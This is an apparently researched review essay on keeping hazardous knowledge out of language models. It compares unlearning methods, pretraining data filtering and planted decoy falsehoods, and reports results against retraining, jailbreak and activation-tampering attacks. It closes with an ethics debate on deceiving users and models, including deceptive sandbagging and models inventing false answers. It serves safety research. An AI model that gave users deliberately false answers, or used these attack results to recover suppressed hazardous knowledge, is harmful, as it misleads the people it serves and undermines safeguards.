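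The choice to test on novels is a more basic limitation for hazardous knowledge. Fiction is full of invented names, such as "Quidditch", that a program can find and replace. Eldan and Russinovich expected more difficulty with non-fiction and textbooks, which have fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas. In a baking manual, for example, replacing "oven" with another word wouldn't hide the relation between temperature and time.

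A later method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), doesn't need the list of substitutes. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), ELM uses the model itself to estimate how an expert and a novice would write about a subject, then trains the model to suppress the words associated with expertise. ELM still aims for a plausible uninformed answer, but it can work on subjects without distinctive vocabulary.

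### Obfuscation and unlearning

Sun and colleagues argue that methods of this kind add knowledge instead of removing it, and call them obfuscation. They describe a model's knowledge as a network of links, for example from a person to a birthplace. Obfuscation adds links to wrong birthplaces but leaves the original link in place, so a well-chosen question may still elicit the correct one.

They define unlearning through a model's uncertainty about the possible answers *Y*, given a subject *X* and a relation *R*. For the secret cake, *X* is the cake, *R* is "bakes at" and *Y* ranges over temperatures. A model has unlearned the fact if it is roughly as uncertain about *Y* as a model whose training data never included the fact. They add that a well-behaved assistant should usually say when it has no information, so admitting ignorance is a second sign of unlearning. A model trained on a decoy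 fails both tests because it confidently gives an answer.

Researchers compared the methods using Wikipedia biographies of ten people and three kinds of question. For the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau, an open question is "Where was Wattenbach born?" A yes-or-no question is "Was Wattenbach born in Rantzau?" or the same question about Geneva. A multiple-choice question lists the true place among false ones. Earlier work had mostly relied on open questions, on which a model that gives a wrong answer can look as successful at forgetting as one that really doesn't know.

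The main obfuscation method in the study was WHP+, a refinement of the Harry Potter technique. It trains the model on generated passages about unrelated people, with the target's name swapped in. This worked fairly well on open questions, where the model claimed, for example, that Wattenbach had been Chancellor of Germany. But the altered Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question about the targets, whether or not that was correct. On five-option multiple-choice questions, it still chose correctly 37% of the time, compared with 74% before the training and 20% for random guessing. For one of the five pairs of people, its accuracy was 72%, higher than the original model's 49%.

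Sun and colleagues then tried to produce ignorance directly, by flattening the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. For each person, a language model wrote 300 to 400 questions. Let *P* be the altered model's probabilities for the *C* options and *U* the flat distribution that gives each option 1/*C*. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a flat target it reduces to

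KL(*P* ‖ *U*) = log₂ *C* − *H*(*P*).

Minimising this maximises uncertainty. On the four-option question about the cake, the ignorant model scores 0, and the model with the decoy scores 2 − 0.24, or 1.76. A second term applies the same measure to questions about other people and keeps those answers close to the original model's. Nobody has to mark the correct option, which could be convenient when the correct answer is dangerous.

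After this training, Llama-3.1-8B declined 92.7% of open questions about the targets, typically replying that it could find no information. With WHP+, the rate was 9.2%. The flattening produced these refusals even though it used only multiple-choice questions and never showed the model a refusal. On five-option questions, the model's accuracy fell to 19% and its uncertainty reached the maximum. A second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, declined 88.2% of open questions after the flattening.

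The refusal rate is weaker evidence of erasure than it may seem. The researchers adjusted the training until the model declined to write about the target, so they partly selected for the behaviour they later measured. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* warns that teaching a model a new way to reply does not eliminate the original knowledge. When Sun and colleagues required a yes or no answer, the flattened model accepted 78% of the true statements and between 58% and 66% of the false ones in their main test. This small difference suggests the model may have retained some of the facts, although there were only 23 true statements. Flattening also reduced accuracy from 77% to 63% on multiple-choice questions that came from the same biographies but didn't concern the person, compared with 73% for WHP+.

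The study covered facts about individuals and models with fewer than 10 billion weights. *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024) found signs that unlearning results on private information may not carry over to more complex subjects. Making a weapon is a more complex subject because it involves many connected facts. Sun and colleagues also didn't test synthetic document fine-tuning. WHP+ trains the model on many conflicting biographies of one person, whereas decoy documents can present one consistent story and explicitly deny the truth. A model trained on newspaper columns that blame pale sponges on an oven at 350°F might well answer "no" when asked whether 350°F is right.

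The researchers themselves see no clear boundary between the two categories. They suggest that, with enough different false answers, it would be easier for a model to drop the original link than to memorise every alternative. Their preferred method is similarly ambiguous, since it also trains the model to give different probabilities from the ones it learned.

### Whether ignorance is the right goal

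Someone can accept the distinction and still prefer decoys to erasure. Much work on unlearning began with privacy and copyright. A person who asks a company to remove their data has good reason to object if the model then makes up false details about them. With weapons, the aim is to stop the attacker from succeeding, and the model's uncertainty matters only if it affects that.

An attacker who gets gibberish or an admission of ignorance turns to other sources immediately, whereas a convincing decoy wastes some of their time first. By this reasoning, a decoy delays the attacker at least as long as an admission of ignorance does, because even an attacker who recognises the decoy at once moves on no sooner.

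The argument leaves out what the attacker might learn from the decoy. Someone who knows that the model's top answer is false can rule it out. On the four-option question, that reduces the attacker's uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.58 (log₂ 3). An ignorant model gives no such clue. Sun and colleagues saw the same kind of trace. The model with WHP+ gave the planted option a probability of 29%, while the flattened model gave it 20%, the same as any other option. For a real technical question with hundreds of plausible answers, eliminating one helps very little. The leaky decoy is more serious because eliminating its false answer exposes the true one.

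A long false procedure may also contain true steps. If the decoy recipe has the wrong oven temperature but the right flour, the rival learns something an ignorant model would not have provided. The benefit of misleading an attacker therefore depends on writing decoys that reveal little true information, both through the model's probabilities and through the surrounding details.

### Forgotten answers in other words

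Erasure can also leak the knowledge it targets, sometimes in a way that makes the true answer easy to recognise. Li, Wang and colleagues found that gradient ascent and its variants move probability from the exact answer in the forget set to other answers that were already likely under the model, many of which rephrase the same fact. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose the forget set says that the cake bakes "at 150°C". Before training, the model gives that phrase 60% of the probability, "in a slow oven" 30% and everything else 10%. Training reduces "at 150°C" to 1%. Even if the other answers share the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities, "in a slow oven" rises to about 74%. Squeezing can raise it further. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a step of gradient ascent can also take probability from the unlikely answers and add it to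 the most likely one. This effect is stronger when the answer being trained against is already improbable.

In one example, Li, Wang and colleagues trained a model to forget a sentence about an author who writes in English "to reach a global audience". They used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent that reduces the pressure on examples the model has already forgotten. The probability of the original sentence dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, but the altered model answered, "She mainly writes in English", which states the same fact in different words. Plain gradient ascent also shifted the model towards rephrasing at first, but the effect faded as the whole model deteriorated. The effect lasted with NPO because the model remained fluent enough to rephrase.

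Their remedy penalises the model's own most confident answers along with the text in the forget set. The more thorough version samples whole replies from the model and adds them to the material to forget. On Zephyr-7B it brought the biology score to 26% while MMLU stayed at 54%, compared with 27% and 44% for NPO. The improvement over RMU, which scored 29% and 55%, was small. Yang and colleagues object that the developer must decide which neighbouring answers belong to the dangerous knowledge, and that a poor choice harms both forgetting and retention.

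Decoy training is less exposed to this problem because it shifts probability toward the false answers. It may still leave a rephrasing unaffected if none of the false documents resembles the attacker's question, which is another reason to vary them.

### What the data and tuning cost

RMU needs little text for a single run. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, trained for up to 100 steps, each using four passages of up to 512 tokens. That is up to about 205,000 tokens from the forget set, roughly a hundredth of the 20 million in a typical collection of decoy documents.

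Most of the expense is in choosing the text and the settings. For WMDP's biology forget set, Li and colleagues collected the scientific papers behind the questions, and for cybersecurity they searched the code-sharing site GitHub. Zhu and colleagues say such expert curation may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They instead had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write textbook chapters. It divided a subject into 10 areas, wrote 20 points on each area for each of four reading levels, and turned each of the 800 points into five chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters became the forget set.

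A forget set that works on one model may not work on another. On Mistral-7B, RMU reduced the biology score to 31% with either this forget set or the expert set. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the score to 28% with the expert set but only to 49% with this one.

The settings need similar care. For RMU, Zhu and colleagues tried three values of *α*, three of *c* and two lengths of training, each with four random samples of the forget set, for a total of 72 runs per combination of model and forget set. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also tuned the target layer and the choice of weights to update. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) used *c* = 20 and *α* = 1,200 at the seventh layer, values between those in the other team's search. Zhu and colleagues also tested directly maximising the model's uncertainty about the forget set, which is probably the most literal way to pursue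 ignorance, but the models lost their fluency.

The flattening method needed little computing time at the scale Sun and colleagues tested. Writing the questions took about 10 minutes per person on one graphics processor, and training took 15 minutes for each pair. Qwen needed more adjustable weights than Llama to start refusing, so this method also requires some tuning for each model.

Decoy documents are easy to generate, but the developer has to invent a convincing falsehood for each important fact, and the model still knows the truth about any fact the documents leave out. Erasure can work from a sample of text on the subject. RMU lowered scores on the WMDP questions even though Li and colleagues never trained on them.

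## The case for filtering training data, and a failed attempt to add decoys

Erasure and decoys are both applied to a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and some of it may remain in the model. Data filtering avoids this problem by removing dangerous documents before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that knowledge a model never acquired would be the hardest for an attacker to recover. A little further training can revive suppressed knowledge, but a model that never learned the subject would have to learn it from the beginning.

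Filtering also seems to complement decoys, because an ordinary model may still know the real recipe after learning a decoy, while a filtered model would know almost none of it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expected that adding false information to a filtered model would protect it further, but they found no convincing benefit in their experiment.

### Filtering 400 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion made up the annealing phase, in which developers finish pretraining on better and more specialised text. Half of the annealing text was also from the web, and most of the rest was academic writing and instructions paired with answers.

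The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for the WMDP benchmark. This stage flagged 8.42% of the web documents. The second stage uses a small classifier model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It checks only the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless.

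The "strong filter" used the word list alone throughout. The "weak filter" added the classifier during the annealing phase, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Both filters discarded a lot of harmless text. The weak filter removed, for example, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. In one test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant.

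The models lost much of the targeted knowledge and little else. Random guessing would score 25% on every test in this table.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 868 questions that are harder to guess from the options | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| The 1,076 questions scored one answer at a time | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
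| MMLU, a general exam | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when it could not see the options together. The filtered models stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice versions. To check whether filtering had merely left the models with too little practice at multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave an unfiltered model and a filtered one nearly 99,000 practice documents in that format. Both gained about two percentage points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them remained.

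### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by retraining them on the 24,453 WMDP biology papers, which include the sources of the exam questions. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, while none of the ten earlier studies in their comparison had gone beyond 3,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

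The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous material. Against ordinary questions, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, but a small amount of retraining undid it. Even retraining on encyclopedia articles about subjects other than biology restored the knowledge. Retraining the filtered models on the same articles did not change their scores, which is probably the best evidence that filtered models have little hidden knowledge to restore.

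O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance rather than tamper robustness because they expect that any model would eventually learn the subject from enough good training text. Their attack took only about 0.2% of the computation used to train the model originally, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. The protection therefore depends mainly on how hard the text is to obtain. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

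The lead researcher has since become more pessimistic. In an autumn post, O'Brien (2026) worried that the study had painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. An attacker can still retrain an open-weight model or put the missing information in its prompt. In 2025 O'Brien thought a model would add little for someone who already had the relevant documents. O'Brien changed that view after running experiments with a fleet of AI agents, which helped enormously even with work O'Brien already knew how to do.

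Readers of O'Brien's posts also objected that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and biology. The 6.9-billion-weight models were too weak to test this. The evidence on scale is encouraging but comes from even smaller models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual fragments of text instead of whole documents. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), that work found filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights.

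Filtering also can't help with models that already exist. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a later project on decoys, gives this as a reason to develop other defences for open-weight models. A developer who has spent millions on pretraining may prefer a method that works on the finished model, even if it is less durable.

### Two sets of false papers

For the decoy experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rewrite the 24,453 papers in two ways.

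For the "weakly corrupted" version, they told Claude to leave common knowledge alone and falsify anything at college level or above. Claude was to replace numbers, technical terms and names with plausible wrong ones, and occasionally invent a word. The result was supposed to convince non-experts.

For the "strongly corrupted" version, Claude had to keep each paragraph's subject but replace the information about it with school-level vocabulary about the parts of a cell. The researchers wanted the result to be "somewhat nonsensical".

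Suppose a baking manual says, "Rest the batter overnight so that the starch absorbs water, then bake at 150°C." A weakly corrupted copy might say, "Rest the batter for nine minutes so that the starch glavinates, then bake at 235°C." A strongly corrupted copy might say, "The batter is a kind of spoon, which folds the apron at 40 grams." Only the weakly corrupted copy contains decoys in the usual sense, because the other wouldn't fool anyone.

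The researchers mixed the false papers into the annealing phase of strongly filtered models, producing one model for each version of the papers. If the rewritten papers were about as long as the originals, each version came to roughly 150 million tokens, or 0.3% of that phase's data. The researchers then ran the same tests and attacks as on the other models.

In multiple-choice tests, the false papers seemed to slow the retraining attack slightly. In the other tests, they did not improve on filtering alone and sometimes made the models less resistant. They often raised the models' scores on the biology questions instead of lowering them. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, given Anthropic's earlier success, and offered two possible explanations.

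### Shortcuts in the exam

The first explanation is that the false papers made the models better at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had already shown that models can often guess the answers on the WMDP biology exam. They gave three larger models the four options for each question without the question itself, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. Three independent random guessers would all be right on one question in 64, or about 20 questions.

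The length of the options is one clue, but subject vocabulary could also help. Suppose a baking exam offers these options:

- The pan absorbs the sugar.
- Cold air thickens the oven.
- The flour evaporates before the eggs do.
- Slow heat sets the starch before the crust browns.

Someone who has read a lot about baking would pick the last one without knowing the question, but it would be harder for someone who had never seen the words "starch" and "crust" together. A filtered model is more like the second person. Training it on thousands of false papers full of biological terms might make it more like the first, even if every statement in them is wrong.

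The filtering results give this idea some support. On the 405 easily guessed questions, the strong filter lowered the score from 73.3% to 49.1%, which halved the model's advantage over random guessing. It also roughly halved the advantage on the other 868 questions. So success on the guessable questions seems to depend on exposure to the subject about as much as success on the others does.

But this explanation is weaker because O'Brien and colleagues evaluated the decoy models on the two stricter versions of the exam, which were designed to reduce guessing. Their published figures imply that the three larger models scored only 27% to 34% on the remaining 868 questions without seeing the question text. The decoy models may have used clues that those three missed, but the stricter versions contained fewer clues.

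Some true information could also have survived the rewriting. Claude had instructions to preserve common knowledge in the weak version, and any advanced fact it overlooked would have stayed true. This would hardly matter in an ordinary model, but even a few true statements could teach a filtered model something that the filter had kept out. O'Brien and colleagues say that incorrect information cannot teach a model correct facts "if done correctly", which leaves open how thoroughly Claude falsified the papers.

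### Thousands of separate falsehoods

The second explanation is that Claude produced the false papers by rewriting each passage separately, without a shared account of what was supposed to be true in the false world. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers therefore didn't give the models any coherent false beliefs.

Suppose ten papers give the cake's baking temperature, and the rewriter replaces it with a different wrong number in each. Nothing in the training data favors any one of these numbers. If a model trained on all ten papers gives each number a probability of 10%, its uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, compared with 0.24 bits for the model with a firm decoy in the earlier example. It has learned that cakes have baking temperatures, but not to give any particular false one. The result would be closer to ignorance, which filtering alone had already produced, than to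 a decoy.

The rewritten papers kept the form and much of the technical language of scientific articles, but nothing ensured that they agreed with one another or stated any one falsehood clearly. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, consistency and direct statement of the false claim mattered most, while scientific form and language made little difference.

The papers probably also repeated each fact too little. Even if all 150 million tokens had concerned the facts behind the 1,273 exam questions, each fact would have received only about 120,000 tokens. The actual number must have been lower, since the papers cover much more than the exam does. In Slocum and colleagues' work, false claims usually began to take hold after one to five million tokens.

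A developer could afford to fix this. At 10,000 documents of 500 tokens each, 1,273 falsehoods would need about 6.4 billion tokens, or an eighth of the annealing phase. Those documents would cost about $25,000 at the price Slocum and colleagues paid for documents from Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with $476,000 for O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining compute contract. Writing that many false accounts without contradictions would be much harder, because many of the facts depend on one another. An author could group related facts into perhaps a hundred universe contexts, but each would still need an expert to make its facts consistent.

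### Training on incompetent answers

In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion weights each to answer harmful requests with plausible replies that would not work. Another team had already trained both models to follow instructions, and had filtered toxic and harmful text out of one model's training data but not the other's. O'Brien and colleagues made the new training data by having Claude rewrite the replies in a collection of harmful requests and replies.

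GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 250 new requests. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are worse for safety.

| Attack | Unfiltered model, before | Unfiltered model, after | Filtered model, before | Filtered model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Automatically searched text | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
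| Tampering with activations | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Retraining all the weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The researchers called the approach largely ineffective. It clearly helped in only one case, when the attacker put examples of compliance in the unfiltered model's prompt. It offered no protection against retraining. In most other cases the scores rose, probably because a model trained to answer harmful requests badly also learns to answer them instead of refusing.

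However, the grading may have understated how well the decoys worked. O'Brien and colleagues designed it to reflect both whether a model tried to comply and whether it would have succeeded, and they had GPT-4o rate each answer's correctness and specificity separately. If the score weights these two ratings equally, a completely wrong but completely specific answer gets 0.5. Decoys are meant to produce exactly that kind of answer, so a score of 0.29 need not mean that the attacker learned anything useful. The retraining result is easier to interpret, because the attack brought the unfiltered model to the same score with or without the incompetent answers.

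This test also differs from planting decoys because the models learned from example conversations rather than documents describing a false world, and because many of the requests depended more on willingness to comply than on specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, and poorly on general tendencies such as toxicity. The same may be true of planting false information, since it can't hinder a model on a task that doesn't depend on information.

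### Why one attempt worked and the other did not

The two main decoy experiments took place within months of each other and reached opposite results, but they differ in almost every respect.

| | Wang and colleagues, April 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | Four dangerous subjects | The technical content of 24,453 papers |
| Coherence | Documents written from a shared description of a false world | Each passage rewritten separately |
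| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished assistant that refuses dangerous requests | A 6.9-billion-weight model with no refusal training |
| Earlier knowledge | Presumably some of the truth | Little, because of filtering |
| Training stage | After all other training | Mixed into the last phase of pretraining |
| Attacks | Jailbreak prompts | Prompts, tampering with activations and retraining |
| Measure | Whether a jailbroken model gives the planted falsehood | Whether the model picks the right answer in an exam |
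| Result | False answers almost every time | No convincing gain over filtering |

The most important difference may be how the studies measured success. Wang and colleagues checked the models' answers for the falsehood they had planted, while O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers on an exam whose wrong options would rarely match anything in the false papers. Filtering alone had already brought the exam score close to 25% when the model saw one answer at a time. Even a perfect decoy could hardly have lowered it further, so the experiment might have missed decoys that worked. Wang and colleagues, for their part, might have found less success if they had also tested whether the true answers were still recoverable.

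Measurement can't fully explain the failure, though. O'Brien and colleagues also hoped that false information would make the models harder to retrain, and their exam was a reasonable way to test that. The false papers slowed retraining only slightly, if at all. Wang and colleagues did not test their decoys against retraining, so the two results don't conflict on this point.

If the failure is real, the most likely reason is a lack of coherence, which fits Slocum and colleagues' findings. Coherence is closely connected with the number of facts, because someone can write and check each of four false worlds, but a developer who needs 24,453 papers almost has to automate the work. A method that succeeds on four subjects may therefore fail on thousands of facts, even with the same model and training.

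The training stage seems less important. *Shallow Beliefs* also mixed synthetic documents into the last part of pretraining, and its models did come to describe reward hacking favourably. The researchers could predictably create new associations with such documents but struggled to override old ones. If so, falsehoods should be easier to plant in a filtered model than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the filtered model has fewer true associations to override. This again suggests that the false papers or the exam caused the failure.

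The effect of the model itself is harder to judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to hold conversations and give complete answers, which makes a planted falsehood easy to observe. The 6.9-billion-weight models had no such training. O'Brien and colleagues released both of their decoy models, so other researchers could ask them open-ended questions and check whether they repeat the same falsehoods, contradict themselves or guess. A stronger test would train two copies of a filtered model on equal amounts of false text, one on papers rewritten individually and the other on documents written from shared universe contexts.

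### Later attempts at scale

Later projects have mostly avoided the problem of planting thousands of consistent falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained 25 separate models for its standard method, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The paper's alternative method handles many facts with one model, but the false beliefs did not persist when a user argued with the model over several turns.

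*Fool's Gold* instead trains an open-weight model to follow a general policy of giving false answers once someone has removed its refusals. The model makes up the falsehoods itself, so nobody has to write a false account of every fact in advance. But it presumably needs to know something about the subject to invent a convincing error, so this approach gives up the main advantage of filtering, which is that a filtered model has no real knowledge to expose.

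*DETER* (2026) has the same aim as O'Brien and colleagues' experiment but doesn't use false information. It also starts from the observation that filtering discards documents that might be useful for protection. It uses the real documents for occasional training updates that suppress the subject during pretraining, and tests whether this makes the finished model harder to retrain than filtering does. This approach needs no invented facts, so it avoids the problem of coherence, but an attacker who gets past it would find a model that lacks the knowledge rather than one that gives false information.

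*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists controlling training data as an unsolved problem. O'Brien now argues that developers need models that do not learn dangerous knowledge through retraining or reason about it when someone supplies it, and that building them will depend more on new science than on scaling up known techniques.

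## The objection to deceiving users and the model

A better method might succeed where O'Brien and colleagues' false papers failed, but some critics would still object to using decoys. They think a developer should not build a model to mislead people, even people who might misuse a true answer.

When a model refuses a request, the person knows that information was withheld. If a model refuses to give the bakery's recipe to a food inspector, the inspector can complain, apply for access or ask someone else. An inspector who gets the decoy has no reason to do any of this, so the developer never hears about the mistake and can't correct it. Decoys can also affect people who never ask about the cake. Once they know that the developer plants false answers, they may wonder whether any answer that turns out badly was planted.

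Many people accept some deception of wrongdoers, such as undercover police work, and a biological weapon could kill far more people than most crimes do. But undercover officers usually have some reason to suspect the person they deceive, whereas a model with decoy information gives the same false answer to anyone who gets past its refusal, whatever their purpose.

### The virology professor

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised the further objection that decoys also deceive the model. In 2025 Kulveit publicly debated this with Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who had proposed Wang and colleagues' project. Kulveit argued that deceiving models would create adversarial dynamics and make them more paranoid and distressed. Kulveit also expected the false beliefs to be brittle, but Marks considered whether they would be an open empirical question.

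Marks accepted the first two concerns for models that a company deploys widely, but not for those that researchers alter for experiments. Even for deployed models, Marks thought that telling the model about the false information would remove most of the harm. Suppose a virology professor announces on the first day that the course contains some false information, included to make students who try to build a weapon more likely to fail or to trigger monitoring systems. Marks expected that most people would find this acceptable and that the students would still trust the professor about other things. A developer could likewise tell a model that it had learned some false virology, without saying which statements were false.

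This did not reassure Kulveit, who compared fine-tuning data to direct instruction because developers choose it carefully to guide the model. Pretraining data inevitably contains lies and propaganda, and users put false statements in their prompts, but lies in fine-tuning data would corrupt one of the few sources a model has good reason to trust. Admitting to them would only confirm the corruption. The model might come to distrust everything it learned through fine-tuning, or reason in unstable ways about which parts were lies. Kulveit also thought people have a duty not to lie, regardless of what the model prefers.

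The main disagreement is about whether the distrust would stay within one subject. The professor's students can compare the course with other books and judge the professor by years of ordinary contact. A model learns most of what it knows about its developer from training that the developer controls, so it has less independent evidence for judging the developer. Marks asked whether Kulveit would object as strongly if the developer mixed the same documents into pretraining data, which already contains many falsehoods. Doing so would weaken the argument about a trusted channel, but the developer would still be lying on purpose.

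Trust between models and developers may also have practical value. Marks suggested that developers might one day want to make deals with models, which would only work if the models believed the offer. Marks conceded that researchers already routinely lie to models in experiments, and that a deployed model might suspect it was in one. Synthetic documents also have honest uses. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents about a model's behavioural specification affected which values it learned from later training. Models that learned to doubt synthetic documents because some contained decoys might also doubt the ones about their values.

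### Telling the model

In their original post, Wang and colleagues had advised any developer that used the technique on a widely deployed model to announce the decision publicly and to tell the model, though not necessarily which claims were false. They noted that current models, when asked, often express discomfort with learning false information, although it is unclear whether models have preferences that deserve moral consideration. They also worried that models would trust people less if they came to expect people to modify their beliefs.

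This advice assumes that a decoy can still work after the disclosure. Wang and colleagues tested something similar with other implanted claims. In the system prompt, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They then asked it whether a description of the true version or the false version was more likely to be true. The warning only slightly reduced its preference for the false version. According to Marks, models that knew about the technique and were told to answer truthfully still could not say which of their beliefs were synthetic.

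A more specific hint had more effect. When the system prompt fully described the true version, the model switched to the true option on multiple-choice questions, but its answers to open questions changed much less. This matters less for decoys about weapons, because an attacker who already had the true description would have little need for the model's answer.

These results suggest that models, at least those of early 2025, can hold both a general warning and a specific falsehood. More capable models might use the warning to identify the decoys.

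### A warning on every document

A developer could also label each false document as false during training. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that such labels barely weaken the model's resulting belief. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, and added several sentences at the start and end of each one warning that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

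The researchers trained a separate copy of a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on the documents for each claim. They asked 50 questions per claim, including some designed to test whether the model believed the claim or was repeating it.

| What the model received | How often it treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No documents about the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
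| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in its prompt, without training | 15.3% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true facts | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that denied the claim directly | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Belief remained about as high when the researchers put a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose above 97% even when they labeled the claim as fictional or as having a 3% chance of being true. The effect appeared in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

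Mayne and colleagues think that training is biased towards solutions in which the model represents the claim as true. A model can still learn to deny the claim, but the denial is unstable under further training. The wording of the denial also matters, because a model has to learn the denial itself to predict "Ed Sheeran did not win". If the denial is a separate warning, the model also learns to predict the false sentence that follows it, in which Sheeran won.

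A developer could therefore label every decoy document as false and still produce a model that gave the false answers. But this would hardly answer Kulveit's objection, because a model that ignored the labels would be no better informed than one trained without them, whereas the professor's students would understand the announcement.

A separate statement might work better, for example that the developer planted some false information about virology. This is an ordinary factual claim, so the model could probably learn it from synthetic documents. The statement would have to stay general, because documents that contradicted a specific decoy, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, would probably remove it.

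The models in the experiment absorbed falsehoods labelled as false almost as readily as unlabelled ones, so there is little sign that labelled falsehoods make current models suspicious of their training. However, Mayne and colleagues measured belief in the claims, not trust in the developer. The models also mostly heeded the warnings when these appeared in a prompt, so a model might still become suspicious if it read about its developer's decoys while working on a task.

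### Announcing the decoys to the public

Public disclosure would give attackers a reason to check the model's answers. Suppose an attacker thinks that an answer has a probability *e* of being false. Acting on a false answer costs *F*, and a check that would reveal the error costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile if

*e* × *F* > *c*, or *e* > *c*/*F*.

A ruined cake might waste 180 minutes of the rival baker's time, and looking up the oven temperature might take 5, so checking is worthwhile if *e* is above about 3%. A rival who expects the model to be wrong 1% of the time won't check, so a secret decoy will succeed. If the developer announces that 10% of the model's baking answers are false, the rival will check every answer and avoid most of the harm.

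The result is different if the only way to check is to bake a test cake, which takes 120 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if *e* is above 67%, so the announcement doesn't help the rival find the errors. But it makes every answer less valuable, especially for a recipe that depends on many such facts, and the rival may decide not to try. Disclosure weakens decoys about facts that are easy to look up, but it could deter rivals when checking is slow and expensive.

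Honest users, such as a food scientist asking about batter, also have to check the answers or accept the risk, and announcing the decoys is fairer to them than keeping the decoys secret. The developer could limit the loss of trust by naming the subjects that contain decoys, but attackers would then also know what to check. Marks suggested a disclosure of this kind to the model, saying that its pretraining data included false virology textbooks but no other deliberately misleading material. Users would have to take the developer's word that there was no other such material unless an independent auditor could inspect the training data.

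Announcing that a model contains decoys could deter attackers even if it contained none. This would spare honest users the false answers, but the developer would be lying to the public about its model.

### What developers' rules say about honesty

Decoys fit poorly with the rules that leading developers publish for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have. Under its rule on partial help, quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, if Claude decides to help with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. The rule forbids "deceptively sandbagging", which means intentionally giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude need not give its reasons for declining, but it should make clear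 that it isn't helping.

The constitution treats honesty as even more important for Claude than for a person because people will need to trust what AIs tell them about the world as AIs become more capable and influential. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes this reason.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The framework includes defaults on honesty and factuality (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). The February 2025 version included the rule "Do not lie" (*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*).

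Read literally, these rules might permit decoys, because they govern what the model does. A model that has fully absorbed a false oven temperature isn't lying when it repeats that temperature, and it isn't intentionally giving a worse answer, because it has no better one to give. But the developer has deceived the user in advance, and the user is just as badly misled, so decoys defeat the purpose Anthropic gives for its honesty rules. The approach in *Fool's Gold*, in which the model invents the falsehoods itself, seems to break the rules even when they are read literally.

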